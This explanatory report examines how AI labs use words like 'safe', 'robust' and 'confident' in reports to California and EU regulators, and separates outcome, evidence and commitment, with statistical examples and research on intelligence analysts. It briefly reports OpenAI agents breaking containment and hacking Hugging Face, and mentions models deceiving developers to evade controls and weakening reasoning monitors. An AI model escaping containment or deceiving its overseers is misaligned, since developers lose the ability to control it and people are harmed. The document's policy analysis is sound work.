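# Overloaded words for confidence in communication between AI labs and regulators

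## What AI labs report to regulators, and in which documents

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, use published reports, confidential summaries and testimony to tell governments how dangerous their models are and what they have done about the danger. They tend to state their conclusions in a few ordinary words, calling a model "safe" or its safeguards "robust", or claiming "high assurance" that a disaster will not happen. These words are overloaded, which means that each can have several meanings and the sentence around it does not show which one is intended. By "safe" a lab may mean that harm is unlikely, that it has tested the model thoroughly, or that it will take responsibility for the consequences if it is wrong. An official deciding whether to intervene needs to know which the lab meant.

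### Who writes and who reads

Few companies have to write these documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how a lab can meet the Act's duties. The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

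The readers have different jobs. Legislators decide whether to pass a new law. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries through a confidential portal, which it describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. It can pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it cannot fine anyone. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53's reporting rules, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly bill analysis.

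The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has far broader powers. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can demand a lab's documents, and a lab that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the documents are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows it to test the model itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code. As a last step, the Commission can use *Article 93* to request that the lab add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

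Outside evaluators make none of these decisions, but they give the other readers evidence that the lab did not produce. One is the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests models and has no regulations to enforce. Outside evaluators often need the lab's consent to provide this evidence. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic gave the institute no access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release.

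### The documents

The model card is the oldest of these documents, a short public sheet on what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. For their strongest models, labs now usually write a system card, a longer document that covers the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. They normally publish it when they release the model. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" before or when a lab deploys a new frontier model, and a system card or model card with the same information counts as one.

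Much of that information is routine, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the statute lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

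A California official can check that each summary is there but will find it harder to judge its quality, because the law doesn't specify a test or set a standard of evidence for the results. The lab may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

OpenAI's system card for its model GPT-6 Astra shows how much reported results can depend on judgement. When OpenAI tested what the model could do if someone tried to misuse it, the model sometimes refused, which left unclear whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, preferring to risk overstating the danger rather than understating it. Martino Lena calls the choice defensible and grants that OpenAI partly disclosed it, but objects that the card does not distinguish a choice about which error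 to prefer from an ordinary technical detail. OpenAI also reported in the card that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway and treated the model's alignment, its trained tendency to behave as intended, as the main safeguard. Readers of the card can see that OpenAI made this decision, but they cannot rerun the tests behind it.

A system card covers one model at one moment. The lab judges that model by its safety framework, a standing policy on which abilities call for which safeguards. An overview by the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and similar policies from Meta and xAI. Anthropic has since replaced the version on that list. Labs began publishing frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 now requires large developers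 to do so. The law sets ten topics that a framework must cover but lets each lab decide what to promise on them. The topics include how the lab sets its thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and handles risks from using models internally.

A lab must follow the framework it writes, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The attorney general can check the lab's conduct against the framework, but the check is firm only where the text is definite. For example, a promise to add "appropriate" safeguards is hard to break. In Europe, labs that sign the Code also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it.

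Risk reports are published at intervals and assess the overall risk of a lab's models, separately from any one release. SB 53 does not require labs to publish them, but it does require large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the California Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules before the bill passed. As a result, outside experts cannot tell the state's officials where a summary is weak.

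The EU's closest equivalent is the Model Report, which a lab that has signed the Code gives the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. For its most capable models, the lab must generally update the report every six months. It must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also hand over all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and it may redact only what national security law requires. The Model Report gives a regulator more to check than any of the other documents, but the public sees at most a summarised version.

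The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it has signed the Code, to keep technical documentation, including the model's test results, and hand it over on request. It also requires providers that have not signed to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act.

Testimony is the loosest form of reporting. An executive or researcher speaks to a legislative committee, usually by invitation, and neither SB 53 nor the Code requires it. Members can press for detail or ask for documents, but they cannot test a model during a hearing. Even so, California's legislature cites testimony from its own hearings in SB 53's opening findings, as evidence of the advances that made the law necessary.

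Labs must also report serious incidents, and the definition of an incident determines which events they have to report. Under SB 53, labs have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most qualifying events involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. When OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California said the event did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The European Code has a category closer to this case, which gives labs five days to report their model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks.

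### Thresholds, safeguards and residual risk

Most of these documents follow the same line of reasoning. Suppose a lab's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. That level of ability is a capability threshold. Before release, the lab tests the model on questions and practical tasks, and the model does well enough to cross the threshold. The lab then adds safeguards, which are measures that make harm less likely, such as a filter that blocks questions about the virus, limits on who may use the model, and staff who watch for suspicious accounts. The risk that remains with all of these in place is the residual risk, and the decision to release should depend on it.

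If 200 people a year tried to misuse the model, and one attempt in a hundred would end in serious harm without the filter, the expected number of serious harms would be two a year. A filter that stops 95 percent of attempts would by itself reduce that to 0.1 a year, or one in ten years. But real attackers may be more inventive than the lab's testers. If the filter stops only 80 percent of their attempts, the expected number is 0.4 a year, or four in ten years, though the lab's test results are the same. Even this estimate is probably too low, because the people who get past a filter are likely to be the more skilled ones.

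AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* observes that labs typically compare test results with a threshold and estimate what the model can do, without estimating the risk itself. But the EU's Code of Practice requires a lab to define measurable tiers of capability, estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be, and leave a safety margin in case tests miss something or attackers get around safeguards. The lab may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Its Model Report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do, so the AI Office can see how much the lab is relying on its safeguards.

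The lab writes its own criteria for "acceptable", and the Code allows it to state the estimate as a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical".

### Why the wording counts for more now

Labs wrote their first system cards when no AI reporting law required them. Since California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the same card can serve as a statutory report, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois will also accept a system card or model card as the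 transparency report.

In Europe, the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For models already on sale when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. A vague sentence about a new model can now lead to a demand for documents, a test by the AI Office or a fine.

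Sources disagree about how far officials in California can check the claims behind labs' wording. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose while empowering government to verify what they claim. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, finds no systematic way to verify anything and predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the statute favours the critics. It protects whistleblowers and requires labs to keep their unredacted files, but it gives no state office the power to test a model.

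The AI Office has that power but may lack the staff to use it. The think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If so, the office will read about many more models than it tests.

Suppose an official in Brussels or Sacramento reads this sentence in a new system card: "Our safeguards are robust and we are confident the model is safe to release." A lab could write this whether its filter stops 95 percent of misuse attempts or 80 percent, so the official can't tell which from the sentence.

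## Three things a confidence word can report: outcome, evidence and commitment

A lab can use a word such as "safe", "robust" or "confident" to report the outcome it expects, the evidence it has, or the commitment it is making. It can mean only one of these, whereas someone who says "I'm confident the bridge will hold" usually means all three: they think a collapse is unlikely, have some reason to think so, and are about to walk across.

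### Outcome

Outcome is the probability or rate of a stated harm, so a lower number is better. A probability suits a harm that might happen once, such as a model escaping its developer's control this year. A rate suits a failure that can recur, such as a filter letting a dangerous request through, and it needs a unit, such as failures per request or per year.

The unit matters because even a rare failure becomes likely over enough uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures a model will produce in use by multiplying its failure rate by the number of queries. At one failure in a million uses, 10 million uses would produce ten failures on average. The chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99 percent. A lab could therefore truthfully call the model "very unlikely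 to fail", meaning in any one use, or "almost certain to fail", meaning at least once in 10 million uses.

The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In the same paper's tests, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1 percent of the time. A lab could reasonably count gibberish as a failure because it is useless to a customer, or not count it because it is also useless to a would-be poisoner.

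### Evidence

Evidence is the amount of reliable information behind a claim. The economist John Maynard Keynes called it the "weight" of an argument and distinguished it from the argument's probability. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes suggested, as a metaphor, that probability measures the difference between the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight measures their sum.

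Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, illustrates the distinction with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are black or white. Someone draws balls from each urn, putting each ball back before drawing again. They draw twice from the first urn and a million times from the second, and half the draws from each are black. For both urns, the natural estimate of the probability that the next ball will be black is one half. But the second urn almost certainly holds 50 black balls, while the first could hold anywhere from 1 to 99. If the next draw from each is black, the share of black draws rises from one half to two thirds for the first urn and hardly changes for the second.

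"Uncertain" is therefore ambiguous too. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts how Keynes later had to explain that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable". A lab that says it is "uncertain" whether its model could help someone make a weapon might have studied the question at length and put the chance at one half, or it might have barely studied it.

Weight is harder to measure than probability. *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (Peden, 2018) notes that philosophers have no accepted method for measuring weight. Counting tests is a fair substitute when the tests are alike and independent, like draws from an urn.

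### Commitment

Commitment is how a speaker acts on a claim, or the penalty they accept if it is false. A lab that releases a model to millions of people has acted on its claim that the model is safe, but if its terms of use disclaim liability, it has accepted little penalty. Another lab might promise to pay $50 million if outsiders break its filter and delay the model's release while they try, which would mean accepting a penalty without yet acting on the claim.

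An action can reveal less about a lab's beliefs than it seems to. Suppose releasing a model would earn a lab $1 billion, and a disaster would cost the lab $5 billion and everyone else another $95 billion. A lab that considered only its own money would release the model if it put the chance of disaster below 20 percent, since one fifth of $5 billion is $1 billion. If it counted everyone's losses, it would release the model only if it put the chance below 1 percent. An official who infers from the release that the lab thinks a disaster very unlikely may be wrong, because the lab may have put the chance at almost 20 percent.

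Penalties narrow this gap only if they are large. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would lower the lab's limit from 20 percent to 19.996 percent, even if the fine were certain to follow a disaster. A fine of $300 million, on the scale that EU law allows for a large company, would lower it to 18.9 percent. Vague claims weaken the penalty further, because nobody can prove a claim false without first settling what it meant.

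### A better record with a worse bound

Suppose a lab tests two AI systems, A and B. A passes all 100 of its tests, while B fails 50 of 100,000, or 0.05 percent. A has the better record, but this is only weak evidence that it is the better system, because a system with B's failure rate would pass 100 tests in a row about 95 percent of the time (0.9995^100 ≈ 0.95).

The useful question is how bad A could be and still have produced this record. If A's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 100 passes is (1 − p)^100, which falls as p rises. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5 percent:

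(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3 percent

If A failed more often than this, it would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies the reliability of AI systems trained by trial and error, uses the same formula. It calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to show, at 90 percent confidence, that a system fails at most 5 percent of the time.

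If n tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also tell companies in their guidance to apply the rule to a side effect that nobody observed in trials.

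For B, the 95 percent bound is the failure rate at which 100,000 tests would produce 50 or fewer failures only 5 percent of the time. When failures are rare, the standard deviation of their number is roughly the square root of that number, here about 7. The bound is about 1.645 standard deviations above the observed number, at 50 + 1.645 × 7.1 ≈ 62 failures. An exact calculation gives 63 failures, or 0.063 percent.

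| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in testing | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100,000 |
| Observed failure rate | 0% | 0.05% |
| 95% upper bound on the rate | 2.95% | 0.063% |
| Failures in 10 million uses, at the observed rate | 0 | 5,000 |
| Failures in 10 million uses, at the upper bound | about 295,000 | about 6,300 |

An official who could tolerate 10,000 failures can accept B, but one who could tolerate only 1,000 should reject it, because B's failures almost certainly number in the thousands. Neither official can decide about A, because it might never fail or might fail hundreds of thousands of times. A would need about 4,700 tests without a failure to get an upper bound as low as B's.

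These bounds assume that the tests resemble real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that without some such assumption, a clean test places no limit on failures after release, because the failures may all occur in situations the lab didn't test.

The bounds also assume that the tests are independent. Labs often write many test prompts from one template, so the model tends to pass or fail them together. With ten prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, Kaur's correction would count A's 100 tests as about 53 independent ones. If the 100 tests were a single conversation in which an expert adapted each attack to the model's last reply, Kaur would count them as one trial.

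One trial can still provide a lot of evidence. Kaur gives the example of an attack that breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold, because 90 percent of acceptable systems withstand it and only 10 percent of unsafe ones do. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts. A lab that reports only its number of tests can therefore make its evidence look stronger or weaker than it is.

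A lab also can't rely on an ordinary 95 percent bound if it checks the result after every test and stops when it likes the answer. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that stays valid whenever the lab stops. It bounds the chance that the next use will produce a kind of failure the lab hasn't seen before. B's count of 50 failures isn't enough to determine that chance, because they could be 50 cases of one fault that the lab can fix, or 50 different faults that suggest many more.

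Few labs can test at the scale of real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models handle billions a day. They measured how likely each test query was to draw out a harmful answer, even when it hadn't done so, and used the riskiest queries to forecast risk at a larger scale. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their method gets more evidence from each query, but an error of a factor of ten could still mean 50,000 failures for B instead of 5,000.

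### One component without the others

Any of the three components can be high while the other two are low.

Suppose a researcher spends an afternoon with a new coding model and guesses that it has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious cyberattack. If the guess is right, the likely outcome is excellent. But an afternoon provides very little evidence, and the lab has neither released the model nor promised anything.

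Another lab attacks its filter 100,000 times and gets through 20,000 times. It knows that 20% of such attacks succeed, to within about a quarter of a percentage point. The evidence is strong but the outcome is bad, so the lab won't rely on the filter and keeps the model in-house.

A start-up that is running out of money releases an AI medical assistant after a few dozen trials, several of which went wrong. It promises to compensate any patient the assistant harms. The start-up's commitment is high because it has acted and accepted a penalty for harm, but its evidence is limited and discouraging.

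All three organisations could call themselves "confident" about something. The invented system card from the background section read, "Our safeguards are robust and we are confident the model is safe to release." Each of the main terms in that sentence has three readings.

| Term | Outcome | Evidence | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "robust" | The filter stops most attacks | Many skilled people have attacked the filter | The lab will rely on the filter without a second barrier |
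| "confident" | Serious harm is unlikely | The estimate rests on extensive tests | The lab will act on the estimate or answer for it |
| "safe to release" | The expected harm is acceptably low | The model has completed the required tests | The lab has decided to release it |

The lab could have written: "Outside testers got past the filter in 100 of 2,000 independent attempts, or 5 percent, with a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 5.9 percent. We will release the model without a second filter, and will withdraw it if the measured rate passes 8 percent." An official may still find 5 percent too high, but can now dispute that specific figure.

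### How much confidence a decision needs

Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, connects evidence with commitment in *Confidence and decision* (2013). He proposes that the more is at stake in a decision, the more confidence people should have in a probability before they let it influence their choice. For example, many people would choose a restaurant on a stranger's tip but would want to know more before choosing a surgeon.

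In Hill's model, a person holds a series of judgements that run from precise to vague. For the barely sampled urn, they might have a little confidence that the chance of black is exactly one half, more that it lies between a quarter and three quarters, and a great deal that it lies between 1 and 99 percent. For the heavily sampled urn, they can have high confidence in one half. The higher the stakes, the more confidence they should require in a judgement before using it to choose. They can then, for example, value each bet at the lowest chance of winning that those judgements allow. If a lot of money depends on drawing black, they value the barely sampled urn at a quarter and the heavily sampled one at a half, and bet on the heavily sampled one. For small change, they can value both urns at a half.

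Statistical bounds can stand in for Hill's levels of confidence for A and B, although Hill ranks the levels without giving them percentages. For a small trial, an official might accept a 50 percent bound, which is 0.7 percent for A and 0.05 percent for B. Before a release to millions, the official might want a 99.9 percent bound. A's figure then rises almost tenfold, to 6.7 percent, while B's rises by about half, to 0.08 percent. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, treats a person's preference as indeterminate if the evidence cannot support a judgement at the level the stakes require. In that case, an official can ask the lab for more tests.

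Hill suggests a rule of thumb that connects confidence in a probability to commitment. The odds someone would accept on a bet reflect the probability, and the amount they would bet reflects their confidence in it.

The theory also gives experts and policymakers separate jobs. Hill imagines two people, Ann and Bob, who have identical beliefs about an urn and face a billion-dollar bet on it. Bob is willing to rely on a judgement that Ann considers too weakly supported for so much money. They differ in caution, which is a matter of values. So Hill would have experts report each judgement and how well supported it is, and policymakers decide how much support a decision needs. A lab that writes only "safe" has done both jobs, and the official cannot see how much support it required.

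Engineers have reached a similar view by studying safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) separate the probability inside a claim from confidence in the claim itself, as when a forecaster predicts sun and adds that such forecasts are right 19 times in 20. A lab can claim that its system poses no cyber risk, which few readers should believe with much confidence, or make a weaker claim that it can support better, such as an upper limit on the probability of a stated loss. Barrett and colleagues agree with Hill that more dangerous systems require more confidence.

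High confidence in a safety case's conclusion is hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case in which every part had to hold. To reach 95 percent confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each part, since 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95. A complete safety case has many more parts.

Hill and colleagues proposed a version of this approach for the UN's climate panel, whose reports already grade both likelihood and confidence. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objected that the panel could not apply it coherently and might mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) defended the proposal in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*. Two experts who both say "high confidence" may mean different levels, so Hill compares each judgement with draws from an urn. An expert might say, "I am as confident of this as I would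 be that the chance of drawing red is at least 40 percent, after 100 draws of which half were red." A colleague who would say "high confidence" after only ten such draws means a lower level of confidence.

### Is the probability enough?

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, can object that a decision needs only the probability of the outcome, because that probability already reflects the evidence. An official who also weighed the evidence separately would be counting it twice.

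The objection has some force, because a Bayesian can rate A as riskier than B despite A's clean record, without a separate measure of weight. If every failure rate seems equally likely before testing, the probability of failure in the next use is 1 in 102, or about 1 percent, for A and 51 in 100,002, or about 0.05 percent, for B. That makes A about 19 times as risky.

Bayesians can also account for the stakes. In Kaur's calculation, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should approve the model only once the odds of "unsafe" fall to 1 to 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1 percent and "acceptable" means half that, this takes 915 tests without harm. For rates a hundred times lower, it takes about 92,000. Higher stakes require more evidence here too, though Kaur uses only probabilities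 and the severity of each mistake.

But the Bayesian's figure for A depends heavily on the starting assumption. Suppose the lab begins by believing that its systems fail about once in 1,000 uses, and holds that belief as firmly as if it had run 1,000 earlier tests. A's clean record then gives a failure probability of 1 in 1,100, or 0.09 percent, which is about a tenth of the first figure. B's stays at 0.05 percent. A regulator who started from a different assumption needs to see the evidence, because the lab's probability alone isn't enough to correct for the difference.

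The objection is therefore stronger against Hill's theory than against reporting evidence. A Bayesian who gives both urns a probability of one half must be indifferent between betting on them. Hill finds this unreasonable, and *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2019) defends the confidence-based theory as a better guide for policy under severe uncertainty. A Bayesian can reject that argument and still want to know whether a lab ran 100 tests or 100,000, because the answer affects how far further results could move the probability and whether more testing is worth the cost.

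### Do the components move together?

Another objection is that outcome, evidence and commitment don't need to be separated because they usually improve or worsen together. A lab that tests heavily will find and fix faults, which improves its outcome and lets it safely commit to more. If so, an official could treat "safe" as a rough score for all three.

This may hold for a careful lab over several years, but it can fail badly for a single test report, because testing less can make the record look better. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran the same prompts on models many times. The estimated failure rate was near zero after a few tries and levelled off only after a moderate number of repeats. So a lab that asks each question once may report a better outcome than one that asks it 50 times, even if their models are identical.

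A lab's commitment can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a rival's launch or an impatient investor. Even if outcome, evidence and commitment agreed nine times in ten, officials would need to find the tenth case, in which a lab with little evidence is about to release its model to millions of people.

### Does overloading distort regulation?

The argument that overloaded words lead regulators to worse decisions has three premises:

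1. A confidence word can report the outcome, the evidence or the commitment.
2. The lab has one of these in mind when it writes the word, and the regulator has another when reading it.
3. The right decision depends on which one the lab meant.

If all three are true, some decisions go wrong that clearer words would have put right.

The first premise is the easiest to support, including in fields outside AI. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns about trials that conclude "the drug was safe" because no patient came to harm. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. "The drug was safe" appears to describe an outcome, but readers cannot judge the claim without that evidence.

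The third premise holds because each weakness has a different remedy. If the outcome is bad and well established, as with B, more tests would mostly waste time, so the regulator should require better safeguards or restrict the system. If the outcome looks good on thin evidence, as with A, the regulator should require more tests. If the lab has little to lose from being wrong, the regulator should consider a larger penalty. EU law provides for all three remedies. But an official who takes "robust" to mean "thoroughly tested", when the lab meant "the filter stopped everything we tried", may not require the further tests that A needs.

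The second premise is about what people think when they write and read these words, so no calculation can establish it, but it is plausible. An engineer who writes "robust" may be thinking of test results, the executive who approves it may be thinking of the release, and the official who reads it may be thinking of the public. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how intelligence analysts express uncertainty, have also argued that confidence has several dimensions. But if officials routinely rely on the test results rather than the word, it matters little what they take the word to mean.

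Another possible explanation is that incentives and withheld evidence, rather than overloaded words, mislead regulators. Labs profit from releasing models, choose which results to publish, and face small penalties in California for misleading statements. If the word "safe" is banned, a lab that wants to hide a weak result will use another word. If the lab publishes the numbers, an official who sees "0 of 100" can calculate the 3 percent bound regardless of the adjective used.

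Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models gives some support for this. Kaur found only one harm rate for which the lab gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine documents gave enough information to tell how independent the trials were.

Complete numbers can still be ambiguous. Anthropic's card for Claude 2, an early model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a refusal, which gives a 95 percent range of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and counted prompts, so the figure isn't the rate at which a user would receive such responses. Kaur notes that readers can't calculate the rate per response from the card.

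The two explanations can both be true, because a lab with a weak result has a reason to prefer a vague word, but they predict different things. Suppose researchers gave officials the same test results with different summaries, one that called the system "safe" and one that stated the outcome, evidence and commitment separately. The wording would matter little if the officials made the same decisions, but would be contributing to bad decisions if they decided differently. The researchers could then keep the summary fixed and remove the results, to see whether that made decisions worse than changing the wording did.

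Kaur's review suggests that missing numbers are a more common problem in public documents than misleading wording. Wording can mislead more easily when the evidence exists but the decision-maker reads only the summary. That could happen at the EU AI Office, which receives full test results from labs that sign the Code but may lack the staff to read them.

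## How readers understand words of confidence

A confidence word misleads a regulator only if the regulator reads it differently from how the lab meant it. Researchers have tested how people read such words, mostly in military intelligence and climate science, where officials also act on other people's judgements. In these experiments, readers could usually distinguish how likely an outcome was from how strong the evidence was when the writer described each in its own sentence, but they did much worse when the writer reduced the evidence to a label such as "high confidence".

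### The reactor at al-Kibar

In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush about a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts were virtually certain the site was military but had no reliable evidence. They had found no plant for reprocessing the reactor's fuel and no work on a weapon. Hayden told the president that the reactor was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he could report this only with "low confidence". Bush's policy allowed a pre-emptive strike only against an imminent threat, and he thought low confidence made a strike very hard to justify. He decided against it, and Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

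Bush needed both parts of the message. He might have ordered the strike if he had heard only that the analysts were nearly certain, and "low confidence" alone might have made him think they doubted that the reactor was for weapons. Five years earlier, US intelligence agencies had judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Readers could take "high confidence" to mean that the claim was 90 percent likely to be true, or that most analysts agreed it was perhaps 60 percent likely.

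Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts. One is the reliability of the available evidence, meaning how far a judgement rests on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions. A doctor who calls a disease unlikely because it is rare has less reliable evidence than one who has run many tests on the patient.

The range of reasonable opinion is how much reasonable estimates differ. When the CIA thought it had found Osama bin Laden, the head of the search team put the chance at 95 percent, and the CIA's deputy director put it at 60 percent.

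Responsiveness to new information is how much an estimate might change with further study. President Obama first asked for more intelligence on bin Laden's compound, then ordered the raid once analysts had no practical way left to gather more. At al-Kibar, analysts could keep watching a reactor that was years from producing material for a bomb, so Bush lost little by waiting.

All three parts describe evidence. None describes the outcome, which Friedman and Zeckhauser treat separately as the probability, or the commitment.

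### What military officers did with separate statements

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested these distinctions on 223 national security professionals, mostly US military officers, who were taking a mid-career course at the National War College. Each read three short scenarios: a raid to free hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and a restriction on air travel after a reported plot.

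In the hostage scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound at either 60 or 75 percent. They had either little reliable evidence or a lot, disagreed either minimally or significantly, and either did or did not expect further investigation could change their assessment substantially. The researchers picked the version of each statement at random, which let them measure each statement's effect separately. The officers rated on seven-point scales whether to act, whether to gather more information first, and whether acting would be ethically problematic or hard to defend to the public.

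Each of the four statements had a statistically significant effect on at least two of the four ratings. Support for acting depended on the probability, the disagreement and the prospect of new information. The effect of reliable evidence on support was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The officers' average willingness to delay, out of seven, shows how they combined two of the statements:

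| | Further study could change the estimate | Further study would change little |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Either reason for waiting raised the average by 0.7 to 0.9 points, a little under half a standard deviation, and both together raised it only slightly more. Disagreement had the most effect on the decision to wait, although Friedman and Zeckhauser had expected it to affect the ethical and political ratings most. They warn against treating these figures as estimates of what would happen in a real crisis, where officials face many other pressures.

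In their second study, they asked 1,000 online respondents with no special expertise to forecast political events, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. Respondents also rated, on five-point scales, how much reliable information they had, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much their own answer might change if they studied the question more. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings differed by three points or more. The differences also followed a pattern. For Clinton's chances, respondents tended to report plenty of evidence and a stable view, but also unusually wide room for disagreement.

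People can therefore handle several aspects of evidence without training, at least when someone has already separated them, as both studies did for their participants. An official who reads "we are confident" in a system card has to separate those aspects without help.

### When the evidence becomes a label

Intelligence reports often combine a probability and a confidence level in one phrase, as in "likely, with moderate confidence". Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested how people read such phrases in two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts. In principle, lower confidence should widen the range of probabilities a reader has in mind without moving its middle, so "60 percent" might become "between 40 and 80 percent". But the confidence label moved the middle of people's ranges more than it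 changed the width. Both analysts and laypeople made this mistake, so experience with the labels did not prevent it.

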